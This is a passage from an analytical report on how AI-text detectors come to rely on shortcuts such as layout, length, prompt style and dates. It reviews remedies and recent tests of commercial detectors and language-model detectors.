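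The researchers ran 13 open detectors. On documents from 2018–2022, editing cut the false positive rate of the detector released with MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different changes in the same directions. Heavier editing was generally associated with larger shifts, although the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector.

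The edits changed the style but not the author or content, so style must have caused the changes in the detectors' results. But making the English more native-like helped writers with one detector and hurt them with another, so "bias against non-native writers" is too simple a description. The study also can't show which features the detectors responded to, because editors change grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure together.

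The absolute rates are much less informative than the changes. Park, Jeong and Kim converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, which gave false positive rates from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for log-rank. Such a threshold can be arbitrary. In *Who Writes What* (2025), GLTR flags 99.3% of the human texts in RAID at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95.

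### Separate thresholds for different groups

If a detector gives one group's human texts higher scores than another's, setting a separate threshold for each group evens out the false accusations, but it can't make the detector better at telling either group's writing from machine text.

Suppose a detector's scores average 0 for native speakers' texts, 1.5 for learners' texts and 3 for machine texts, and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector flags every text scoring above 1.64, it flags 5% of native speakers' texts, 44% of learners' texts and 91% of machine texts. Raising the threshold to 3.14 for learners cuts their false positive rate to 5%, but the detector catches only 44% of the machine texts that learners submit.

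*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairOPT, a program that chooses such thresholds automatically. It sorts texts into 60 groups by length (three categories), formality (two), sentiment (positive or negative), and the personality that a classifier infers from the style (five). It then adjusts each group's threshold in small steps to improve accuracy and F1, and stops when the groups' results are similar enough.

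Across nine detectors, the thresholds cut the average gap in false positive rate between the worst-treated and best-treated groups from 95 percentage points to 43, which is still far too big for a tool used to accuse people. The detectors also remained weak, with an average accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 63.8% at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 50% for guessing.

FairOPT's groups are also based on properties of the text, so nobody has to ask students about their background. But the study doesn't report results by the writers' native language, so it's unclear whether FairOPT would have helped the people who wrote the TOEFL essays.

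Length is the easiest property to adjust for, because anyone can measure it. Many detectors average a statistic over all the words, and averages over fewer words vary more. With a quarter of the words, the standard deviation doubles, so a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the human average is only 1.16 above it. The false positive rate then rises from 1% to 12.2%, according to *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026). This assumes that the average score doesn't change with length. In the paper's real log-likelihood scores it did, and a single threshold flagged fewer short human texts than intended, rather than more.

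Setting a separate threshold for each text length brought the average false positive rate back to the intended 5%, but none of the three training-free detectors tested caught 80% of machine texts at any length from 10 to 200 tokens. The paper estimates that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%, and recommends that detectors give no verdict when a text is too short.

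## How can shortcuts be removed?

A developer can delete a misleading cue from the training texts, make it equally common in human and machine texts so that it doesn't help tell them apart, or change the training so that the detector's output doesn't depend on it. All three are harder when the cue is in the wording instead of the layout.

The effect of a remedy is easy to overstate, because a detector may score higher on new text for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as training on more data. A better test is to change the cue and check whether the detector's classification stays the same. A lower score on text similar to the training data can also be a good sign, because a detector that no longer uses the shortcut should lose the accuracy it gained from it.

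### Cleaning both classes

The dataset tool TextMachina, by Sarvazyan and colleagues, cleans its texts in a fixed order:

1. Discard machine texts in a different language from the human texts.
2. Repair garbled characters.
3. Remove technical markers and phrases such as "As a language model".
4. Strip spaces and line breaks from the start and end of every text.
5. Group texts of similar length within each class, then shorten them until both classes have a similar spread of lengths. Drop any text under 10 tokens.
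6. Drop empty texts.
7. Drop duplicates, both within a class and across the two.
8. Drop failed generations.

Before generation, the tool also measures the length of the human texts and sets the generator's minimum and maximum length to match. If a prompt contains the opening of a human text, the tool removes that opening from the human copy so that both versions start at the same point.

These steps would not have removed the line breaks from the arXiv abstracts, because step 4 affects only the ends of a text and no other step changes the line wrapping inside it. Sarvazyan and colleagues support the tool by pointing to a contest in which more than a hundred teams used its data. The contest shows that people can train detectors on the data, but not that those detectors rely less on shortcuts.

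The evidence for matching lengths is better. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on Reddit comments and on text from the older models GPT-2 and OPT, then tested it on Amazon reviews. They scored detectors by the AUROC for false positive rates up to 1%, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A score of *s* means that the detector catches a share of roughly 2*s* − 1 of the machine texts, averaged over that range.

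The detector scored 0.765 with no controls and 0.769 when the human and machine training texts were all about politics. When Rivera Soto and colleagues also cut every training text to at most 64 tokens, the score rose to 0.844 and the share of machine texts caught rose from about 54% to 69%. They conclude that the detector had been using length as a shortcut. This is plausible, but the test texts were short too, so shorter training texts may have helped partly by resembling them.

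Truncation is cheap, but it discards text that might contain real evidence of authorship.

### Normalizing the format

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested normalizing the formatting before training, which does affect line breaks. The table compares the results with those from training on raw text, using macro-F1 averaged over their ten scientific subsets.

| Detector and training text | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gap |
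|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, raw | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| RoBERTa, normalized | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |
| DeBERTa, raw | 0.878 | 0.649 | 0.229 |
| DeBERTa, normalized | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.227 |

Voznyuk and Grabovoy report that normalization cuts the gap between RoBERTa's scores on familiar and new text by a third, or 0.104. Of that, 0.074 comes from a lower score on familiar text and only 0.030 from a higher score on new text. A narrower gap is a poor goal in itself, since a detector that guessed on every text would have no gap.

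The effect was much larger than average where the cue was strong. RoBERTa detectors trained on the raw arXiv abstracts had failed completely on the four benchmarks without the cue, scoring 0.333. Detectors trained on normalized abstracts averaged 0.652. The one trained on COLING's abstracts scored 0.744, the one trained on SemEval's scored 0.680, and the one trained on M4's scored 0.530. The M4 detector may have done worst because M4 contains many duplicate abstracts.

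There is good evidence that normalization made the detectors rely less on formatting. Their in-domain scores fell on the arXiv subsets, as expected if they had been using line breaks to classify text. Scores hardly changed on collections without a strong formatting cue (0.958 to 0.964 on CHEAT, for example), so normalization doesn't simply improve every detector. DeBERTa's results also barely changed, which makes sense because its tokenizer already discards line breaks.

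Still, 0.652 is a weak score. A RoBERTa detector trained on CHEAT itself scores 0.964 on that dataset, so most of the remaining difficulty must come from the words, which normalization does not change.

Normalization takes almost no compute, but it deletes any real evidence in the layout, and the detector's users have to normalize each submitted text in the same way.

### Varying the prompts

A detector trained on text from one prompt can learn the style that prompt produces, as Park and colleagues argued about the HC3 detector. To try to remove this shortcut, they retrained the detector with more prompts, using answers to 2,000 new questions from ELI5. For each question, they collected a human answer, a ChatGPT answer to the plain prompt, and a ChatGPT answer to a prompt with four extra instructions about tone and structure. Retraining took less than an hour on two graphics processors.

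The table shows the detector's AUROC before and after retraining.

| ChatGPT version and texts | Plain prompt | Changed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| March, ELI5 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.78 → 1.00 |
| March, news | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.91 |
| March, Wikipedia | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| June, ELI5 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| June, news | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.64 → 0.99 |
| June, Wikipedia | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.45 → 0.99 |

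The gains are large and extend to news and Wikipedia, which weren't in the new training data. But the detector also improved a lot on news generated with the plain prompt, so the new data must have fixed a problem besides the prompt. One candidate is the stray space before punctuation in HC3's human answers, if the new human answers didn't have it.

Park and colleagues also retrained the detector on different parts of the new data, which helps separate the causes. They tested each version on machine texts written under changed instructions and measured the average probability it assigned to human authorship, so lower values are better.

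| Machine texts in the new training data | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 28% | 58% |
| Plain prompt only | 26% | 9% |
| Changed instructions only | 10% | 9% |
| Both | 2% | 0.4% |

With the March version, adding more text from the plain prompt barely helped, so the improvement came mainly from the variety of prompts. With the June version, plain-prompt text alone accounted for most of the improvement. Training on both kinds of text worked best for each version. Training only on text from the changed instructions made the detector slightly worse on plain-prompt text, which suggests that a new prompt introduces its own bias.

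This comparison comes closer to measuring reliance on shortcuts than a higher AUROC does, though it covers only machine texts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that retraining did little to improve detection of some texts that a separate paraphrasing model had reworded. On the March version's Wikipedia passages, for instance, AUROC rose only from 0.848 to 0.854. They also acknowledge that the method can't be applied to training-free detectors, which have no training data to vary.

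### Pairing texts and learning from mistakes

Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, goes much further with its training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the method and reports the company's own tests of it.

Emi and Spero start by pairing every human text with a close machine counterpart, which they call a synthetic mirror. For a restaurant review, they ask the model for a review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same length. For an essay, they ask for a suitable title, then for an essay with that title and the same length as the original. Some prompts also include the opening of the human text, which pushes the model towards its style. They adjust the prompts by hand for each kind of text to avoid giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay". *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper on machine text that people have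 disguised with rewriting programs, uses the same kind of prompts.

More pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples for each kind of text, and accuracy never rose above 98%. Emi and Spero suspect that most texts are so easy to classify that the network learns almost nothing from them. They therefore search for difficult ones:

1. Train a detector on 40,000 examples of each kind of text, half of them human and half machine.
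2. Run it on a pool of about 28 million human texts from 2021 or earlier, leaving out 4 million for testing.
3. Collect up to 10,000 texts of each kind that it wrongly flags.
4. Generate a mirror for each, add both versions to the training data, and retrain.
5. Repeat until the detector stops improving.

Training the detector on human texts that it wrongly flags as machine-written can remove a shortcut that nobody has identified. Suppose the detector treats having only one paragraph as a sign of machine writing. A search for false positives will then collect many one-paragraph human texts, and adding them to the training data makes the cue much less predictive. But the search finds only cues that make human text look like machine text. A cue that makes machine text look human, as line breaks did for the HC3 detector, may cause few false positives and go unnoticed.

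Emi and Spero report these false positive rates on the human texts they held back:

| Human texts | Before the search | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| English learners | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Student writing | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Email | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| All, weighted by kind of text | 2.29% | 0.02% |

A hundredfold drop would be a major improvement, but it doesn't show which cues the detector stopped using. Most of these texts come from the same sources as the training data, so the detector could still rely on a shortcut tied to those sources. The comparison also leaves out how many machine texts each version misses, and a detector can lower its false positive rate just by labeling more texts as human.

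Email is the most informative row, because Emi and Spero kept email out of training. They report two figures for the improved detector on email, 0.00% in this comparison and 0.8% elsewhere. They also state that performance on student writing didn't change, although the table shows a large drop. The general trend is believable, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact numbers.

Emi and Spero normalized the spacing and quotation marks in a separate benchmark of about 2,000 documents before testing Pangram on it. Pangram was 99% accurate, and formatting is unlikely to explain that result.

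The training pool also includes 165,000 texts by English learners. Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, which Emi and Spero had kept out of training, and about five of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. Zero errors in 91 essays is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, so the larger collection is stronger evidence. Adding such texts to the training data can change how the detector ranks learners' writing against machine text, which setting separate thresholds for different groups can't do.

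The main difficulty is getting enough data, because few researchers have millions of texts that they can be confident people wrote. The human texts also have to be old, while their mirrors, the AI texts generated to match them, are new. Matching the topic and length doesn't remove that difference in age.

### Giving less weight to easy examples

Developers can also keep the texts as they are and change how much each one counts in training. Voznyuk and Grabovoy first fit a bias model, which sees only the suspected cues. They used their surface probe for this. Each training text then gets the weight

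*w* = 1 − *p*

where *p* is the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label. Texts that the cues already classify correctly count for little, and texts that contradict the cues count for a lot.

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts, a line break predicts the right label 95% of the time. The 1,900 texts that fit the pattern get a weight of 0.05 each and the 100 exceptions get 0.95 each, so both groups have a total weight of 95. After weighting, the line break is right half the time, which is no better than chance, so the detector has to find other evidence.

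The method fails when the cue predicts the label almost perfectly. On the SemEval abstracts the probe is right about 99.7% of the time, so 20,000 texts contain roughly 60 exceptions. Those 60 would carry as much weight as the other 19,940 combined, and they may be unusual in other ways. Voznyuk and Grabovoy limited each weight to ten times the average, but they report that the bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.99, which left almost every text with a weight near zero. After this training, both RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave every SemEval abstract the same label.

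Across all ten subsets, RoBERTa with reweighting had a macro-F1 of 0.836 in-domain and 0.657 out-of-domain, both lower than with normalization alone. The gap between the two scores was also smaller, at 0.179, which again shows that a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better detector. DeBERTa's scores fell to 0.773 and 0.597. It had no access to line breaks even before reweighting, so the weights reduced the influence of useful examples to suppress a cue it wasn't using.

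Reweighting did slightly better where the bias model was less certain. Out-of-domain scores rose from 0.733 to 0.748 for detectors trained on GPABench2's computer science abstracts, and from 0.669 to 0.684 for those trained on IDMGSP. These gains could be due to chance, and higher scores alone don't show that the detectors stopped using the shortcut. Reweighting can target cues such as average word length, which no cleaning script can remove. But someone has to identify the cue first, and if it is partly a real sign of machine authorship, reweighting suppresses that signal too.

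### Hiding the generator from the detector

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove whatever distinguishes one source of text from another, without anyone having to name the cue. *EAGLE* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) treats each generator as a separate source, with the aim that a detector trained on text from older models will also recognise text from newer ones.

EAGLE's detector has a RoBERTa encoder whose output goes to two classifiers. One predicts whether a human or a machine wrote the text, and the other predicts which generator's collection the text came from. Ordinary training would change the encoder in ways that help both classifiers. EAGLE puts a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the generator classifier. The layer passes the encoder's output forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by a negative number, −ω.

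Suppose the signal for one of the encoder's weights is 0.4 and ω is 0.5. The encoder receives −0.2, so it adjusts that weight in the direction that makes the generator harder to identify. Meanwhile, the generator classifier continues training to identify the generator. If training works, the encoder's output contains little information about the generator but enough information to separate human from machine text.

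EAGLE has another component that deals with small changes in wording. It makes a copy of each text with some words replaced by synonyms, and trains the encoder to give the copy and the original similar representations. The full training objective is

L = (λ₁/2)(L_original + L_copy) + λ₂ L_similarity + λ₃ L_generator

The first two terms measure errors in telling human from machine text, on the originals and on the copies. L_similarity is low when a text and its copy have similar representations, and L_generator measures the generator classifier's errors. The λ values set the weight of each term.

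Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained their detector, EAGLE, on news articles from older generators, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GROVER, and tested it on text from generators missing from the training data. For GPT-4, they used 2,000 articles from CNN and the Washington Post and had the model write 2,000 more from the headlines. They report that EAGLE came within 4.7% of a detector trained on labelled text from the generator being tested.

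That result is useful, but it measures performance on new generators, not reliance on any particular cue. The method should work best on cues that differ between generators, such as words that one model overuses. It provides no mechanism for removing a cue that all the machine texts share. If every human article had line breaks and no machine article did, line breaks wouldn't help to identify the generator, so the reversed signal wouldn't discourage the detector from using them. The same applies to the style produced by using a single prompt with every model.

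The extra classifier is tiny and adds little computing time, but the developer needs labeled text from several generators and has to tune the weight of each part of the objective.

### Training on several tasks at once

Li and colleagues' detector, MELD, takes almost the opposite approach by training its encoder to recognise generators. An ordinary detector puts all machine text into one class, so it can score well overall while doing badly on text from a rare generator. MELD learns a separate test for each of seven groups of generators, such as GPT, Llama and Claude, and gives all seven equal weight in training.

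The encoder maps each token to a point in a 48-dimensional space. Training places eight reference points for human writing and one for each of seven groups of generators. A token looks like GPT's writing, for example, if it is closer to the GPT point than to the nearest human point. MELD combines the evidence from all the groups into one score for each token, then averages the highest quarter of the token scores so that a short machine passage in a long human document still affects the document's score.

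The training objective adds three smaller tasks:

L = L_detect + 0.15 L_edit + 0.15 L_group + 0.10 L_format

L_detect covers the seven tests. L_edit measures errors in naming what the model did to the text, such as polishing, paraphrasing or summarizing it. L_group measures errors in naming the group of generators. L_format penalizes the detector for scoring the same text differently in two random layouts.

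Li and colleagues also change the data to reduce shortcuts. They matched about 1.25 million machine rewrites to human arXiv passages with the same topic, field and mathematical content, and similar length. They then randomly removed or inserted line breaks in both classes. Before this step, the density of line breaks alone identified the human version in 93% of pairs, but afterwards it did so in only 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

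Several versions of MELD were trained, each with one part missing, to see what that part contributed. The format test below uses 186 documents, without normalization, and counts how many human texts each version wrongly flags as AI-generated in the layout where that version does worst.

| Version | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives | Human texts flagged in the worst layout |
|---|---|---|
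| Complete | 98.3% | 3 |
| Without the format task | 96.8% | 16 |
| Without naming the generator group | 96.1% | 4 |
| Without naming the edit | 97.5% | 3 |
| One text removed from every pair | 94.6% | 4 |
| Half of the pairs removed | 96.7% | 4 |

The format task clearly made MELD less dependent on layout, while the naming tasks mostly raised its detection score. The last two versions lost the same amount of data, so the two-point difference between them suggests that keeping complete pairs helps. However, each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

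MELD also did well in the larger test with eight layouts, in which ModernBERT-Detect had depended heavily on format. In its worst layout, MELD wrongly flagged 1.8% of human passages. Rewriting a passage by machine typically changed MELD's score 31.7 times as much as changing the layout did, and this ratio was far lower for the other three detectors. The comparison favours MELD, because it had trained on a very large number of pairs made in the same way. Even so, the test measured reliance on format directly, and few other methods have such measurements.

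In normal use, MELD also strips markup, invisible characters and extra spacing from each text before scoring it, so the layouts that Li and colleagues tested don't affect its scores.

The evidence on wording is weaker. Li and colleagues tested MELD on two DeepSeek models, whose group was missing from the training data, and it caught 98% of their rewrites at a 1% false positive rate. But those models followed the same prompts as the training generators, so a detector that had learned the prompts' style could also have caught their rewrites. The machine rewrites also use longer words than the human originals, averaging 6.09 characters against 5.83, and Li and colleagues did not remove this difference. The difference may be a real sign of machine writing, but MELD could rely on it where it doesn't hold.

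MELD is expensive to reproduce. Its training collection has 10.3 million labelled examples, and its encoder has about a billion adjustable weights.

### Learning style from human authors

Rivera Soto and colleagues avoid most of the problems with machine-text datasets by learning style from human writing. They trained a network called UAR on Reddit comments by five million users. The network learns to give similar representations to comments that one person wrote at different times, and different representations to comments by different people. Because people discuss many subjects over months or years, style should identify an author more reliably than topic does.

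To detect machine text, one collects a few known examples from a generator, and UAR turns them into a single list of numbers, **a**. It does the same for the texts in question, which gives **b**. The score is the cosine similarity between the two:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction, so the styles are alike. For instance, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

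Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this on newer models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and on kinds of text other than Reddit comments. The scores below use the same restricted AUROC as the length experiment, and each group contains ten short texts by one author.

| Method | Gets examples from the target generator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UAR | Yes | 0.958 |
| Prototypical network, trained on machine text | Yes | 0.948 |
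| SBERT, which represents meaning | Yes | 0.716 |
| Log-rank | No | 0.775 |
| RoBERTa detector, trained on machine text | No | 0.558 |

A score of 0.958 corresponds to catching about 92% of the machine texts, while the ordinary RoBERTa detector catches about 12%. Most of that advantage seems to come from having examples of the target generator, because the prototypical network, which compares a text with known examples but learned from machine text, did almost as well as UAR. The comparison with SBERT better supports the claim about style, because SBERT, which represents meaning, had the same examples as UAR and did much worse.

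Another experiment by Rivera Soto and colleagues took the examples away. They trained a classifier on UAR's representations, using text from GPT-2 and OPT, and compared it with an ordinary RoBERTa detector:

| Test texts | UAR with a classifier | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Same generators and topics as in training | 0.855 | 0.967 |
| Newer generators | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Newer generators, new topics | 0.526 | 0.514 |
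| Newer generators, new kinds of text | 0.541 | 0.501 |

The style-based detector did worse on familiar text and only slightly better on new text. Rivera Soto and colleagues correctly describe it as more robust, but in the last row it caught about 8% of machine texts, compared with almost none for the other detector.

The examples can also reintroduce a prompt shortcut. For the Amazon reviews, the known examples and the test texts came from the same kind of prompt, so some of the similarity may reflect the prompt instead of the model. The method is also less effective when the user doesn't know which generator to look for. UAR scored 0.682 when given one example drawn at random from several models and one short text to judge, meaning it detected about 36% of the machine texts.

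## Do the strongest detectors of 2026 still depend on shortcuts?

Researchers have traced shortcuts most clearly in older public detectors, such as those trained on HC3 or GPT-2 output. The best current detectors make far fewer errors. But few researchers have tested whether changing a single cue changes these detectors' results, so most of the evidence about them is error rates.

### Commercial detectors in 2025

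In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.AI with OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For every passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length.

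The first two columns of results use a threshold of 0.5. For the last column, Jabarian and Imas adjusted each threshold so that the detector would flag at most about 0.5% of the human passages, a limit they call a policy cap. The ranges cover the four generators.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed | Machine texts missed under the 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
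| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.AI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
| GPT-2 detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 99.7–99.9% |

Pangram misses less machine text under the cap because it had flagged no human text at a threshold of 0.5, which left room to lower the threshold. Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram can meet the cap and still catch machine text reliably.

GPTZero's 100% miss rate under the cap makes it look worse than it is. The cap allows about ten false positives, but GPTZero flagged about 14 human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With four or five fewer false positives, it would have met the cap and missed less than 3% of machine texts. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds for the cap on the same passages they used for scoring, which makes every detector's results look better than they should.

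Their collection contains cues of its own. Its human and machine texts are well matched in length but differ in reading level. On the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade needed to read a text, human Amazon reviews average 7.4 and machine ones between 9.6 and 14.1. Human novels average 44.8, because some old novels in the collection have no full stops and the formula counts each excerpt as one sentence. A 967-word sentence would score about 380, so about one novel in ten would have to lack full stops to produce that average.

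One human news article that Jabarian and Imas print is missing spaces between some sentences, and one machine passage is a chatbot's refusal to write a joke. Jabarian and Imas didn't run a surface probe, but one would probably have done fairly well. The companies keep their detectors' training data private, so outsiders can't tell how much it overlaps with these public sources of reviews, news and novels.

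### Few false accusations, more misses

Later tests confirm the low false positive rates. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 well-known authors, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.AI flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. The researchers had removed titles and headings from every passage so that the detectors couldn't rely on them.

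*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports an even larger test, on 20,100 web pages from a control period when machine text should have been rare. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. Because web pages vary so much in subject and style, a detector that often treated some common feature of human writing as a sign of machine text would be unlikely to flag so few.

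These rates depend on what counts as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for the "AI" label on college application essays from before ChatGPT. Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts as flags raised its false positive rate about tenfold.

A low false positive rate doesn't rule out the opposite kind of shortcut, a cue that makes machine text look human. Pangram's training method could also overlook such a cue, so the machine texts it misses are more revealing.

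Epoch AI showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a short, plain prompt.

| Detector | Plain prompts missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.AI | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

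The models and topics were the same, so the instructions and examples must have caused most of the difference. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Even strong detectors seem to depend partly on a style that language models use by default and can partly drop. But this failure is much smaller than the reversed scores of some training-free detectors, and Pangram detected about 90% of the imitations.

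A detector that catches text disguised by one program may miss text disguised by another. When Jabarian and Imas ran their machine texts through a disguising program called StealthGPT, Pangram missed at most 5% for any generator and kind of text, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. But Pangram missed nearly all the text that Karr and colleagues disguised with Undetectable AI.

Language also affects detection. On a multilingual benchmark, Pangram 4 caught only 71% of non-English machine-generated texts, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

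### Language models as detectors

Asking a chatbot who wrote a text used to work badly, but the best models now rival Pangram. Desai and colleagues gave language models one document at a time from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews, web pages and academic writing, with no examples or web access. The researchers asked the models to judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose, quote their evidence, and estimate the share of the document that AI had produced. They counted a document as AI-generated if that share was 0.5 or more.

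Ten models judged all 36,427 documents. The table shows how four of them and Pangram 4.1 performed on the prose. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a cheap Chinese model with downloadable weights.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Fully machine texts caught | Machine prose with human ideas caught |
|---|---|---|---|
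| Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 96.7% | not scored |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |

A detector that makes no errors on 9,687 texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.03%, so this evidence doesn't show which of Pangram and Carbon has the lower error rate. Progress has been fast. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) averaged 55% accuracy on prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) averaged 94%.

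The false positive rates apply only to English texts whose authorship Desai and colleagues trust. They left out 2,002 other documents labelled human, including all those not in English and some web pages that may contain machine translation or AI-written summaries. Their accuracy figures for the whole collection include those documents and imply that Sol flagged roughly 5% of them, compared with 0.1% of the trusted texts. Pangram flagged at most about a dozen. Some of these flags are probably correct and the rest would be false positives, but the data don't show which.

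The accuracy of about 80% on machine prose with human ideas is partly due to how strictly Desai and colleagues define machine prose. They count any human text that has passed through a language model. In the lightest edits from one dataset, the model changed a median of 2% of the words, so calling such a text human is hardly a serious mistake. Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on these texts because it labels a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing.

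### Machine ideas in human words

A small part of the collection tests whether a detector mistakes content for evidence of authorship. It contains 50 short stories that a language model devised and people wrote in their own words. A detector that treats a stock plot or an explicit moral as a sign of machine prose should wrongly flag these stories.

Opus and Carbon labelled the prose of all 50 stories as human, while Pangram and Sol each flagged two. DeepSeek flagged 15 (30%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, flagged 49 (98%). On the collection's ordinary human texts, DeepSeek had flagged only about 3% and Flash-Lite about 18%. The weaker models seem to use content as a shortcut and the stronger ones mostly to avoid it. Some of the increase could come from the type of text, since all 50 are short stories and the ordinary human texts are of mixed types.

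The stories may also have offered an easy cue. In one about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the prose as human and gave ungrammatical phrases such as "mistook greatness with size" as the deciding factor. A detector that uses such mistakes to recognise human prose might do worse on similar stories that are carefully written or copy-edited, but Desai and colleagues didn't test this.

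### The date test

A date can also act as a shortcut. Most texts known to be human-written are old, so a detector could treat an old date as evidence of human writing. This would mislead it whenever a language model rewrites an old document.

Desai and colleagues found signs of a shortcut in Opus's explanations. For 9.5% of the fully human texts, the explanation was that a date in the text placed it before language models. When Opus gave the same explanation for machine prose with human ideas, it classified the prose correctly 35.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for such texts overall. This looks like strong evidence that old dates misled it.

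The researchers then tested the effect of the dates. They took the 190 documents in their 860-document sample that mention a year, changed every year to 2026 except in web addresses and arXiv identifiers, and ran the same prompt again. Of the 190 documents, 76 were fully human, 40 were fully machine-written and 74 combined human ideas with machine prose.

They also ran the original texts twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The second run serves the same purpose as the placebo in a format counterfactual. Each cell gives the number of verdicts that changed to AI, then the number that changed to human.

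| Detector | Ideas, years changed | Ideas, same text rerun | Prose, years changed | Prose, same text rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29 / 1 | 8 / 3 | 18 / 4 | 9 / 6 |

For the first three models, changing the years altered at most four verdicts on ideas or on prose, about as many as rerunning the same text. With the years changed, DeepSeek switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas to "AI", far more than the eight in its rerun, so it does rely on dates.

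Relying on old years is a shortcut because it helped DeepSeek judge ideas but not prose. Without the old years, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 69.5% on ideas but rose slightly on prose, from 68.9% to 71.6%. Treating an old date as a sign of human ideas usually gave the right answer because 150 of the 190 documents had human ideas. But the same cue was misleading about the prose in the 114 documents where a machine wrote it.

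### Why the explanations and the edit disagree

Opus had low accuracy when it mentioned a date, but the date didn't necessarily cause its errors. Arguing that a text predates language models supports the conclusion that a human wrote it, so Opus will make that argument more often when it is going to call the text human anyway.

Suppose a detector's verdicts don't depend on dates. Given 1,000 machine rewrites of old documents, it correctly labels 800 as machine-written but mistakes 200 lightly edited ones for human writing. Its explanations mention the old date for 5% of the machine verdicts (40 texts) and 50% of the human verdicts (100 texts). The detector is then right on only 40 of the 140 texts where it mentions the date, or 29%, compared with 80% overall, even though the date affected none of its verdicts.

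The reasons a model gives for its verdict may therefore not be what produced it. A language model writes explanations by producing plausible text, and its training data presumably includes a lot about what distinguishes AI writing. Desai and colleagues found that models' explanations match earlier research on AI text, for example by treating hedged claims as a sign of a machine. That makes the explanations plausible, but a model could have learned the same signs and still base its verdict on something else.

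In these tests, the model writes its reasons before its verdict, so they could influence the answer, but they don't seem to matter much for prose. When Desai and colleagues added structured reasoning to a simpler prompt for Sol, its accuracy on prose barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.5%, while its accuracy on ideas rose from 92.0% to 96.6%. Sol can also reason before it writes its answer, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning.

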